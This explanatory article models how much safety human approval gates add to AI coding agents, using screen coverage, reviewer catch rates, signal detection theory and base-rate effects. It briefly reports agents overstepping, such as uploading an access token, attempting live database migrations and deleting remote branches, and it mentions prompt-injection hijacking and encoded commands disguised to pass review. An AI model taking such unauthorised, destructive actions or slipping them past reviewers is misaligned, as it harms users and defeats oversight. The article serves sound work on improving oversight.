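# How much safety human sign-off adds as AI agents ask for more approvals

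## What an approval gate does and how its catches are counted

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps and chooses at least some of those steps itself. Besides returning text as a chatbot does, an agent edits files, runs programs, updates databases or makes payments through *tools*, the connections to other systems that its operator gives it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, describes agents in roughly these terms, though the field has no agreed definition.

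Some of those actions are hard to undo. Many agents therefore run behind an approval gate, a step at which a proposed action waits until a person approves or refuses it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found run-time approval in 15. A gate protects only when a harmful action reaches the person and the person refuses it. One can calculate, or at least estimate, how often both happen.

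### What reaches the reviewer

IMDA lists four levels of human involvement. At the strictest level, a person approves every action. At the middle levels, the agent needs approval only at significant steps, or only at critical ones such as deleting a database or making a large payment. At the loosest level, the person just observes. IMDA also considers continuous oversight of everything impractical at scale, so most gates need a screen, which is a rule or a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) that selects the actions a person must decide on. Sending an action to a person is called escalation.

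The simplest screens are fixed rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code, its agent for programmers, can read and search files without approval but needs approval for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and file edits. OpenAI's rival product, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area that usually covers the current project. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex edits files and runs commands freely there but asks before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. Any outside tool call labeled "destructive" also needs approval. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, written for companies building agents on Amazon's cloud, recommends tiers: reads need no approval, low-risk writes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need something stricter.

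Other screens estimate risk. Wang and colleagues found systems that pause when a risk score passes a set level, when a command matches a dangerous pattern, or when the agent's own confidence drops. For any screen, the cut-off is its setting, and the escalation rate, *e*, is the share of all proposed actions that it sends to a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval, an escalation rate of 7.2%.

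Most of these harmful actions are not sabotage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on an internal log of incidents in which agents uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster and attempted migrations against a live database. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code base), and the agent issued a command to delete the branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Malicious text on a web page can also hijack an agent. The gate's remedy is to stop the action, whatever the cause.

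People have to agree on what counts as harmful, which is less settled than it sounds. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had three AI-simulated reviewers label 125 deliberately difficult agent actions. The "pragmatic" reviewer marked 87 as safe, and the "cautious" one marked 45. Simulated reviewers are a weak substitute for people, but the problem is real, and every rate below assumes that someone has already defined harm.

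### Four outcomes of a review

Once a request is in front of the reviewer, four things can happen.

| | Reviewer refuses | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Catch: the harm does not happen | Miss: the harm goes ahead |
| **Harmless request** | False refusal: useful work stops | The work continues |

The reviewer catch rate, *q*, is the probability that the reviewer refuses a harmful action that reaches them. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that they refuse. Neither rate is much use alone, since a reviewer who refuses every request has a *q* of 1.

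scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed a third of the threats, and 7% of players approved every prompt. While 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. About a third of the commands in the game were threats, so the miss rate does not carry over to real work. The results do show why a reviewer's ability to tell harmful commands from harmless ones (sensitivity) must be distinguished from their readiness to refuse (threshold).

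What the reviewer sees also matters. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, some prompts contained only a request to allow the action, others showed the raw command, and the most detailed included an explanation of the risk or a preview of every changed line. Prompts to approve a single command, the most common kind, tend to show the least.

### Why the two rates multiply

Suppose a company's agents propose 1,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful. The share of proposed actions that are harmful, called the base rate (*p*), is then 0.1%. The screen escalates 100 actions a day, so *e* is 10%. It escalates 90% of the harmful actions, and this share is the screen coverage (*s*). The reviewer refuses half of the harmful requests that arrive.

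Over 1,000 days the agents propose 1,000 harmful actions. The screen lets 100 of them straight through and nobody looks at them. The other 900 reach the reviewer, who refuses 450 and approves 450. So the gate stops 45%:

overall catch probability = *s* × *q* = 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45

More than half of the harm gets past this gate, even though its screen works nine times in ten. Of the 550 failures, a stricter screen could catch the 100 that nobody saw, but not the 450 that a person saw and approved. Even a perfect screen would only raise the gate's catch rate to 50%, because the product of the two rates can't exceed the smaller one.

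Medicine has long used the same arithmetic. When a clinic runs a cheap test first and gives a second test only to those who test positive, a patient has to test positive twice to count as a case. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of true cases it detects. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on tropical diseases, gives the combined sensitivity as the product of the two tests' sensitivities.

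That formula is exact only if the second rate describes the cases that the first test sends on, which is why *q* covers only harmful actions that reach the reviewer. *Comparison of Overall Sensitivity and Specificity across Different Newborn Screening Algorithms* warns against treating the two tests' rates as independent, and the same applies to approval gates. For example, if half of all harmful actions are blatant and half are subtle, a screen that escalates all of the blatant ones and half of the subtle ones has an *s* of 75%. If the reviewer would refuse 90% of the blatant actions and 10% of the subtle ones, the average over all harmful actions is 50%. Multiplying 75% by 50% gives 37.5%, but the true figure is 47.5%, because blatant actions make up more of what reaches the reviewer, who catches 63% of the harmful actions escalated. If the screen instead removed the blatant cases and left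 only subtle ones for the reviewer, multiplying by the 50% average would give a figure that is too high.

Anthropic's *auto mode*, which uses a classifier in place of the person, provides a real example of this multiplication. A fast filter checks each action, and a slower reasoning step re-examines only what the filter flags. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping, the filter alone missed 6.6%, so its coverage was 93.4%. The two steps together missed 17% and caught 83%, which implies that the reasoning step caught about 89% of what reached it. The sample is small and includes only cases that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out harm that nobody noticed.

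### What the catches are worth

A catch probability becomes a quantity of harm once one knows how many harmful actions there are and how bad each one is:

expected harm prevented = number of actions × *p* × harm per action × *s* × *q*

The gate's net benefit is this amount minus the delay to the agent, the reviewer's time and the useful work lost to false refusals. The delay and the reviewer's time grow with the number of escalated requests. The lost work grows with the number of harmless requests in the queue multiplied by the false refusal rate. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* calculates the net benefit of paired medical tests in the same way, counting the cost of the second test only for patients whom the first one flags.

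Some invented prices illustrate the calculation. If the one harmful action a day would cost 10,000 dollars, the gate prevents 4,500 dollars of harm a day on average. Each of the 100 requests takes one dollar of reviewer time and causes 50 cents of delay, for a total of 150 dollars. If the reviewer refuses 2% of the roughly 99 harmless requests, at 20 dollars of lost work each, that adds about 40 dollars. The gate therefore saves about 4,310 dollars a day, and it would still break even if the harmful action cost only about 420 dollars. At prices like these, even a mediocre gate is worth having, but that doesn't settle whether anyone should rely on it.

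Pausing for approval can save time overall, because catching a mistake early can avoid rework later. In *When Should Users Check?* (Weitekamp and MacLellan, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their errors. They finished 13.54% faster when they confirmed the work at well-chosen intermediate points than when they checked it only once at the end. The study covered ordinary task errors, not dangerous actions. AWS warns that agents can also stall indefinitely when no reviewer is available. It recommends a time limit after which the system would typically block the action, which amounts to a false refusal if the action was harmless.

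How much a refusal disrupts the work depends on what the agent does next. Trębacz and colleagues counted 720 escalated actions, of which an automatic reviewer denied 7. The agent found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. They also describe how users who tire of interruptions switch to a mode with no gate, which reduces screen coverage to zero. The formula does not account for this effect.

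A single figure for harm per action also hides differences in severity. Turan assigns a penalty of 50 points for letting through an action that should never run, 5 for letting through one that only needed approval, and 1 for escalating a safe one. If a reviewer catches mostly the 5-point cases, a calculation based on average harm will overstate how much harm the gate prevents.

### Numbers that resemble a catch probability

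Organisations rarely know *s* × *q*, because nobody keeps a list of the harmful actions that slipped through. Instead, they often use three figures from their logs: the number of actions reviewed, the approval rate (the share of requests that the reviewer approves), and the share of refusals that turned out to be justified. Here are five possible reviewers for the gate in the running example. Each handles the same 100 requests a day, so the number of actions reviewed cannot distinguish them.

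| Reviewer | Approval rate | Refusals that were justified | Overall catch probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses half of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones | 97.6% | 18.5% | 45% |
| Refuses just as often, but at random | 97.6% | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| Refuses only the most blatant tenth of harmful requests | 99.9% | 100% | 9% |
| Approves everything | 100% | No refusals | 0% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0.9% | 90% |

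A count of reviews is the weakest of these forms of evidence. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that when approvals at banks and insurers are a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than it is under the written policy.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is good at catching harm, although IMDA recommends monitoring how often people override agents. The top two reviewers in the table have identical approval rates, but one catches twenty times as much harm as the other. When almost every request is harmless, good and bad reviewers both approve almost everything. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and that rate alone is consistent with either good or bad reviewing. Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's automatic reviewer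 approved 99.1% of real requests, but they needed a separate set of synthetic cases to learn that it denies 90.3% of overreaching actions.

The share of refusals that are justified can rank reviewers who catch less harm above those who catch more, because it doesn't count the harmful requests they approve. A reviewer who refuses only blatant cases scores perfectly on this measure but lets 91% of the harm through. Refusing everything gives one of the worst scores in the table and the highest catch probability, but it also blocks all useful work that needs approval.

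### What happens when the screen asks more often

Lowering the cut-off makes the screen escalate more actions, which raises both *e* and screen coverage, because the extra requests include some harmful actions that would otherwise have run without review. If escalating a harmful action always meant catching it, the obvious policy would be to escalate more. Turan's cost table is nearly equivalent to that assumption, since a dangerous action adds at most one point once it has gone to a person. Under that table, the lowest-cost policy on the 125 hard actions was to escalate almost everything.

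Either setting of Anthropic's classifier could screen actions before a person reviews them. If the error rates held in that role, the fast filter would send the reviewer about 86 requests a day from the fleet of 1,000 actions, because it also flags 8.5% of harmless ones. The full pipeline flags only 0.4% of harmless actions and would send about five. Coverage would be 93% with the fast filter and 83% with the full pipeline. A reviewer who catches half of the harmful actions in either queue would catch 47% of all harmful actions with the fast filter and 42% with the full pipeline. The fast filter loses that advantage if its longer queue lowers the reviewer's catch rate from 50% to 44%.

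Turan compares a guard that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates five hundred, and supposes that most people would call the second one safer. They would be right if the reviewer read the five-hundredth request as carefully as the fifth. Raising *e* raises *s*, but it may also change *q*.

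## Telling harmful requests from harmless ones: sensitivity and threshold

Predicting how a longer queue changes the reviewer catch rate, *q*, requires knowing what *q* depends on. In signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, it depends on two things: how well the reviewer can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and how much evidence of harm they need before they refuse. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, traces the theory to military research on detecting aircraft by radar. Radiologists later adopted it to assess how well they read images.

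### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose we could score how dangerous each request looks to the reviewer. Harmful requests would score higher on average, but some harmless ones look alarming too. Turan's set of 125 agent actions includes a command that deletes `node_modules`, a folder of downloaded code that a programmer can easily restore. It also includes disguised harmful commands, such as a deletion command encoded as a string of characters that look meaningless. If we plotted the scores of many requests, the harmless and harmful ones would form two overlapping humps.

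The simplest version of the theory assumes that both humps are bell curves (normal distributions) of the same width. If we set zero at the centre of the harmless curve and measure distance in standard deviations, the centre of the harmful curve is at *d'* (pronounced "d-prime"), which is the reviewer's sensitivity. The curves coincide when *d'* is 0, so the reviewer can only guess, and they barely overlap when it is 3. *d'* is different from the "sensitivity" of a medical test, which corresponds to *q*.

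The curves can overlap even when the reviewer sees everything clearly. O'Brien and Feldman, in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, give the example of height. Anyone can read the figure 5'6", but it could belong to a man or a woman. They cite a 1971 experiment in which people sorted heights as male or female, and the measured *d'* agreed with the value expected from the two distributions. Approval requests are similar because the reviewer can usually read the command but may still not know whether it will do damage.

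The reviewer refuses whenever the apparent danger exceeds a threshold, *k*. To turn *k* into rates one needs the function Φ (phi), which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so Φ(0) is 50%. Φ(1) is about 84%, and Φ(−1) is about 16%. The two rates are:

false refusal rate = 1 − Φ(*k*)

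*q* = Φ(*d'* − *k*)

The false refusal rate is the share of the harmless curve above *k*, which is one minus the share below it, or 1 − Φ(*k*). The harmful curve is centred at *d'*, so the threshold is *k* − *d'* from its centre, and the share above the threshold is 1 − Φ(*k* − *d'*). Because the curve is symmetrical, this equals Φ(*d'* − *k*).

If a reviewer refuses 3% of harmless requests, Φ(*k*) is 97% and *k* is about 1.88. They then catch Φ(0.12), or about 55%, of the harmful requests that reach them if their *d'* is 2, but only Φ(−0.88), or about 19%, if it is 1. In the running example, where 100 of the fleet's 1,000 daily actions reach the reviewer, either reviewer would refuse about three harmless requests a day, and their logs would look almost the same. With a screen coverage of 90%, though, the gate would stop 49% of harmful actions with the reviewer whose *d'* is 2 and 17% with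 the other.

### Being strict and being able to tell

The table shows what reviewers of different sensitivity catch at different levels of strictness.

| False refusal rate | Catch rate if *d'* = 1 | Catch rate if *d'* = 2 | Catch rate if *d'* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 37% | 75% |
| 3% | 19% | 55% | 87% |
| 10% | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 20% | 56% | 88% | 98% |

Going down a column, the threshold drops and the reviewer refuses more requests, both harmful and harmless. Going right, the reviewer gets better at telling the two apart. A reviewer with a *d'* of 1 can match the more able reviewer's 55% catch rate, but only by refusing 19% of harmless requests, or about 19 a day instead of three.

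Each column traces what statisticians call an ROC curve, the set of catch rates and false refusal rates available to a reviewer of fixed ability. McClelland stresses that no point on the curve represents better judgement than another, because the points differ only in how much the person fears each kind of error. Experiments show that people do shift their thresholds when the consequences of those errors change. He suspects that such a shift occurred in the Persian Gulf after 1987, when the crew of the USS Stark failed to detect two incoming missiles and 37 sailors died. The next year the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Two incidents can't establish a shift in threshold, but a reviewer who had just approved a request that led to disaster might well start refusing more. Their catch rate would then rise even if they were no better at recognising harm. Where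 the threshold should be depends partly on how rare harmful requests are.

The formulas also work backwards. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models choose to act, gives the standard estimate:

*d'* = z(*q*) − z(false refusal rate)

Here z is the inverse of Φ, so it converts a share back into a distance from the centre. The reviewer described earlier who refuses half of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones has a *d'* of about 2.05, while one who refuses equally often but at random has a *d'* of 0. Papers in this field often report the threshold as *c* = *k* − *d'*/2, which is measured from the midpoint between the two curves.

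The same calculation, applied to the error rates given earlier for Anthropic's classifier, gives a *d'* of about 2.9 for the fast filter alone and about 3.6 with the slower reasoning step added. These estimates are rough because the harmful and harmless actions came from separate samples, but they suggest that the reasoning step makes the classifier better at telling the two apart, as well as more lenient.

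Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue for applying signal detection theory to human oversight of AI. Laws and guidelines around the world require oversight that reduces risk. In the researchers' view, this depends on people reliably detecting errors, which include both inaccurate and unfair outputs. With signal detection theory, researchers can study what affects a person's sensitivity to errors separately from what affects their tendency to report them. The paper groups these influences by whether they come from the task, the system or the person.

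Their case is conceptual, not experimental, but the distinction between sensitivity and threshold matters in practice. If reviewers miss harm because they hesitate to refuse, a company can change the incentives or make refusing easier. If they miss it because they can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, urging them to be stricter mostly makes them refuse more harmless requests. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, add that an auditor could tick off training and a stop button without learning whether the overseer detects anything.

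### What sets sensitivity at a gate

The evidence a reviewer sees limits how high *d'* can be. For example, the command `make clean && make` is meant to delete old build files and rebuild a program, but what it deletes depends on a separate file in the project. It may remove only temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Even an expert who sees only the command can't tell which files it will delete.

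Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested how much it helps to give approvers better evidence. Their system, Caper, runs each proposed command in a sandbox and records which files it changed, which protected files it read and which network connections it attempted. An approver reads a short report of these effects before deciding whether to keep or undo the result. The approver in the test was a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, rather than a person.

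One of their benchmarks contains 102 dangerous tasks, each with a safe twin. The request and the command are identical in both versions, and only the code that the command runs differs. Among the approvers that judged by text, a guardrail model called TS-Guard blocked 8.8% of each version and Claude Code's auto mode blocked 3.9% of each, so both had a *d'* of zero on this test. With the effects report, Caper's approver blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the safe twins, which implies a *d'* of about 3.3. This *d'* is imprecise because the 1.0% is a single twin out of 102.

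This benchmark exaggerates the difference for ordinary work, because Wu and colleagues designed it so that reading the command doesn't reveal the harm. On a broader set of coding tasks, 19.7% ended in harm with no approval step, between 14.8% and 18.8% with the systems that judged by text, and 6.7% with Caper. The report can also miss harm because it describes one run in a sandbox, and code that waits for a later date or detects the sandbox could behave harmlessly during the check.

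In Wu and colleagues' tests, extra text was a poor substitute for a report of the command's observed effects, which was the only addition that reduced both harm and the blocking of safe tasks. Without that report, giving the same model the full conversation instead of the command alone cut the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 44.1% to 17.6%, but raised the share of safe twins blocked from 52.0% to 61.8%. Much of that improvement looks like a lower threshold for blocking. Letting a model predict the command's effects cut harm further, to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

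An agent's account of its own work can also move the threshold. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The models saw either no account of how the assistant had reached its recommendation or a description of the steps it had supposedly taken, the most detailed of which included a false claim of verification. They rejected between 99.3% and 100% of the bad recommendations regardless of the account. The model most affected rejected 58% of correct recommendations when it saw no account and 96% when it saw the most elaborate one.

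The two most advanced models barely changed. A review that exposed the error was also always on screen, which often won't be true at an approval gate, and catch rates this close to 100% make a change in sensitivity hard to detect. But the false refusals are clear. Chen and colleagues reduced them sharply, without eliminating them, by labelling each review with the restaurant it described. The labels added no opinions about the restaurants, but they let the checker connect the evidence to the decision.

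A reviewer can better tell harmful requests from harmless ones by combining several clues. O'Brien and Feldman give the standard result that *m* independent clues with the same *d'* have a combined *d'* √*m* times as large. In their experiment on detecting faults in a mechanical system, four gauges each had a *d'* of 0.649 and together had a *d'* of 1.298, twice as large. For a reviewer who refuses 3% of harmless requests, going from one clue with a *d'* of 1 to four independent ones raises the catch rate from 19% to 55%. People often do worse than this formula predicts. The clues at a gate are also rarely independent. If an agent has misunderstood its task, for example, both its command and its explanation of the command will reflect the same mistake.

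The square-root rule also shows how reading time affects sensitivity. In that example, a reviewer who stops after one clue has half the sensitivity of one who reads all four, even though the screen showed them the same information, so condensing the evidence matters. On the broader set of tasks, Caper's median report took up 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record of what the command did. At 250 words a minute, and treating both as ordinary prose, the report would take roughly 36 seconds to read and the raw record 42 minutes. Approving without reading at all is a lapse, which is a separate problem from low sensitivity.

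Expertise determines what a reviewer can do with the evidence. O'Brien and Feldman compare classification to sorting school photographs into former classmates and strangers, which is difficult because it depends on memory, even when the pictures are clear. Similarly, a report that an agent changed a configuration file means little to someone who doesn't know what the file controls. Wu and colleagues found something similar when they gave the effects report to a weaker model. It blocked far fewer safe twins than before (4.9% instead of 53.9%), but 33.3% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, compared with 7.8% for the stronger model. Models are an imperfect guide to how much training would help people.

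The screen also affects *d'*, because it determines which harmless requests the reviewer has to tell from harmful ones. When the screen is strict, the harmless requests it sends are mostly ones that look suspicious. Lowering the cut-off adds plainly harmless requests, such as a command that lists files, which are easy to approve. The reviewer's measured *d'* can therefore rise as the queue gets longer, even though they judge the difficult requests no better than before.

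### Where the assumptions may fail

Danger may have several dimensions, and a reviewer can be good at judging one and bad at judging another. Wu and colleagues told their approver to consider several questions separately, including whether the action stayed within the user's request, whether it touched passwords or security controls, and whether it set something up to run later. Caper reduced the share of tasks ending in code tampering from 16.7% to 2.6%, but the share ending in data destruction only from 27.3% to 14.3%.

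A single *d'* can hide such differences. Suppose half of the harmful requests are deletions, for which the reviewer's *d'* is 3, and half are data leaks, for which it is 0.5. At a false refusal rate of 3%, the reviewer catches 87% of the deletions and 8% of the leaks, or 48% overall. Someone who knew only the overall rate would estimate a *d'* of 1.8 and predict that a reviewer strict enough to refuse 10% of harmless requests would catch about 70% of the harmful ones. That reviewer would actually catch 59%, because they would still miss most of the leaks. If every harmful request were a leak, the same reviewer would catch 8% rather than 48% at the 3% false refusal rate.

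The two curves may also differ in width. Harmful requests plausibly vary more than harmless ones, since they range from a blatant attempt to erase a disk to a small change that looks like routine maintenance. If the harmful curve is centred at 2 but is one and a half times as wide, a reviewer who refuses 3% of harmless requests catches 53% of harmful ones, close to the figure for equal widths. A reviewer who refuses 20% catches 78%, whereas the equal-width formula fitted to the first result would predict 87%. In both examples, the simple model overstates the benefit of strictness.

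O'Brien and Feldman describe how researchers can check for unequal widths by asking people to rate their certainty, for instance from one to six, instead of answering yes or no. Each step on the scale is then a separate threshold. If the estimated sensitivity changes from one step to the next, the widths are unequal, and a *d'* measured at one level of strictness won't apply at another.

The theory also requires someone to say which requests are harmful. Langer, Baum and Schlicker acknowledge this for fairness, where a researcher must choose a standard before counting errors. For agent actions, three language-model personas labelled Turan's 125 actions, and he measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The result was 0.52, usually described as moderate agreement.

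Much of the disagreement seems to be about the threshold. The pragmatic persona marked 42 more actions as safe than the cautious one did, so they disagreed on at least 42. Their pairwise kappa of 0.42 implies at most about 55 disagreements. Most of their disagreements are therefore consistent with two raters who see similar dangers but tolerate different amounts of risk.

Even so, the choice of standard can greatly change a reviewer's score. If a company counted as harmful everything the cautious persona considered unsafe, the pragmatic persona could catch at most 38 of 80 harmful actions (48%) by refusing what it considered unsafe. If the company used the pragmatic persona's standard instead, the cautious persona would wrongly refuse at least 42 of 87 harmless actions (also 48%). Better evidence and more reading time wouldn't remove these errors, because each persona would be applying its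 own standard correctly.

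## When harmful requests are rare: the effect of the base rate

A reviewer with a *d'* of 2 can catch 37% of harmful requests or 88% of them, depending on how many harmless ones they are willing to refuse. The best threshold for refusing depends on how bad each kind of error is and how often harmful requests arrive. If harmful requests are rare enough, a reviewer who reads every request carefully and weighs the two errors correctly will still approve most of the harmful ones.

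### The threshold that costs least

Suppose first that every action goes to the reviewer, so a share *p* of the requests is harmful. A harmless request costs something if the reviewer refuses it, and a harmful one costs something if the reviewer approves it. The miss rate is 1 − *q*, or Φ(*k* − *d'*), so the average cost of errors per request is:

(1 − *p*) × (1 − Φ(*k*)) × cost of a false refusal + *p* × Φ(*k* − *d'*) × cost of a miss

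Raising *k* slightly prevents some false refusals and adds some misses. How many of each depends on how high the two curves are at *k*. The total cost is lowest where the saving equals the loss, and that is the point where the harmful curve is β (beta) times as high as the harmless one:

β = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false refusal / cost of a miss)

For two bell curves of equal width whose centres are *d'* apart, the ratio of their heights at *k* is exp(*d'k* − *d'*²/2), where exp is the exponential function. Setting this equal to β and solving for *k* gives the best threshold:

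*k* = *d'*/2 + ln(β)/*d'*

The first term puts the threshold halfway between the two centres. The second raises it when β is above 1, which happens when harmful requests are so rare that their rarity outweighs the greater harm of missing one. The table assumes a *d'* of 2 and treats a miss as 100 times as bad as a false refusal. Its last column leaves out the reviewer's time.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Best threshold | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Cost saved compared with approving everything |
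|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 84% | 16% | 68% |
| 0.1% | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% | 28% |
| 0.01% | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 5% |

The reviewer is equally able and attentive in all three rows. At these costs, the reviewer should refuse any request that has more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. For a request that looks exactly as dangerous as the average harmful one, the harmful curve is 7.4 times as high as the harmless curve. If one request in 100 is harmful, this one has a 7% chance of being harmful, and the reviewer should refuse it. If one in 1,000 is harmful, the chance is 0.7%, and the reviewer should let it through.

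Even when harmful requests are rare, reviewers should catch many more of them if they have better evidence. At a base rate of 0.1%, a reviewer with a *d'* of 3 should catch 77% of harmful requests, while one with a *d'* of 1 should catch 4%.

The result also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false refusal. Making a miss ten times as bad offsets a tenfold fall in the base rate, so if a miss were 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal, the best catch rate at a base rate of 0.1% would be 84% again. A ratio of 100 is probably far too low for an action that could wipe out a company's customer records.

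A reviewer's refusal rates also imply a relative cost for the two kinds of error. In the running example, a reviewer sees 100 requests a day and refuses half of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. That is the best policy for someone of their ability only if a miss costs about 13 times as much as a false refusal. The invented prices given earlier, 10,000 dollars for a miss and 20 dollars for a false refusal, give a ratio of 500. At that ratio, the same reviewer should refuse 96% of harmful requests and 39% of harmless ones, which would cut the daily cost of errors from about 4,540 dollars to about 1,100.

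Few programmers would put up with 38 wrongly refused requests a day. If false refusals lead people to switch the gate off, each one costs more than the 20 dollars assumed here, and the best threshold is higher than the one calculated.

### How escalating more dilutes the queue

When a screen chooses what the reviewer sees, the *p* in these formulas should be the queue base rate, the share of escalated requests that are harmful:

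queue base rate = *p* × *s* / *e*

In the running example, the harmful share of requests in the queue is 0.1% × 90% / 10%, or 0.9%. The screen makes harmful requests nine times as common in the queue as among all the fleet's actions.

That enrichment shrinks as the screen escalates more actions, because lowering the cut-off adds actions that are less likely to be harmful than those already in the queue. The table shows this for a fleet that takes 1,000 actions a day, one of them harmful, with a screen whose *d'* is 2. (The screen in the running example is somewhat better, at about 2.6.) The last column gives the best catch rate for a reviewer with a *d'* of 2 and the same 100-to-1 costs.

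| Escalation rate | Requests a day | Screen coverage | Queue base rate | Best reviewer catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 37% | 3.7% | 95% |
| 10% | 100 | 76% | 0.76% | 81% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 100% | 0.1% | 44% |

Increasing requests from 10 a day to 100 roughly doubles the coverage, so harmful requests become almost five times as rare in the queue. Increasing them from 100 to 1,000 adds 900 requests a day but, on average, only about one more harmful request every four days. The reviewer's best catch rate falls from 95% to 44%, even though the reviewer in this model never gets tired or skips a request.

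This analysis assumes that the reviewer's evidence is independent of the screen's, and that the reviewer treats all requests in the queue alike, without knowing which ones the screen found most suspicious. If the reviewer could see the screen's risk score for each request and combined it perfectly with their own judgement, their *d'* would rise from 2 to about 2.8 by the square-root rule, and their best catch rate with every action escalated would be 73% instead of 44%. In practice the gain will be smaller, because the reviewer and the screen look at the same command and their evidence will overlap.

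Research on *learning to defer* studies machine-learning systems that decide the easy cases themselves and pass the hard ones to a person. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three such methods on chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up 3.21% of the training images. When the methods deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of the rarer class, which made that class four to five times as common among the deferred cases as in the whole set. The rarer class was over-represented at every deferral rate, but less so as the methods deferred more.

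This is the same dilution, measured on real classifiers, but Pesenti and colleagues don't model how it affects the person. In a separate study, they tested how people respond to different mixes of cases, but they fixed the mixes in advance and did not link a person's error rate to the deferral rate. They note that designers in this field usually assume human accuracy stays the same whatever the system defers, and they dispute that assumption.

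### How people respond to rare targets

So far, we have assumed an ideal reviewer who knows the base rate and applies the formula. Psychologists have measured what real people do, mostly in visual search, where someone looks for a target in a cluttered picture. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). Researchers call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

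An ideal observer would also miss more targets when they are rare. Someone with a *d'* of 3 who wanted only to make as few errors as possible would miss 7% of targets at a prevalence of 50% and 51% at a prevalence of 1%. The people in the experiment may have had a different *d'*, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that misses can rise a lot without any lapse of attention. However, minimising the number of errors is the wrong aim when one kind of error is much worse than the other.

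*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the best summary of this research. It is a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing a condition in which 1–30% of trials contained a target with one in which 40–60% did. When targets were rare, people's thresholds were 1.80 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). That is a very large effect by the usual conventions of psychology, although it is measured in standard deviations of people's scores, not units of *k*. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

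The shift was also larger when the gap in prevalence was larger, as expected if people adjust to the actual rate rather than having a separate mode for rare targets. For approval gates, this suggests that making harmful requests rarer mostly changes how readily reviewers refuse and has little effect on how well they can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues found about 140 eligible effects but could analyse fewer than half, because the original publications didn't include enough data. Shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, which can mean that null results went unpublished, although the researchers think real differences between the studies are a more likely cause. Most of the rare-target conditions had a prevalence between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%. A fleet of agents with one harmful action in 1,000 is well below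 that range, unless its screen raises the share of harmful actions in the queue for human review.

The most relevant result for such low rates comes from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted those 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Players may also have been less familiar with the rarest items, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap. But Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, thought players were responding to how often each individual item appeared. If he is right, a reviewer who regularly sees dangerous deletions could stay alert to those and still miss the one request a year that leaks a password.

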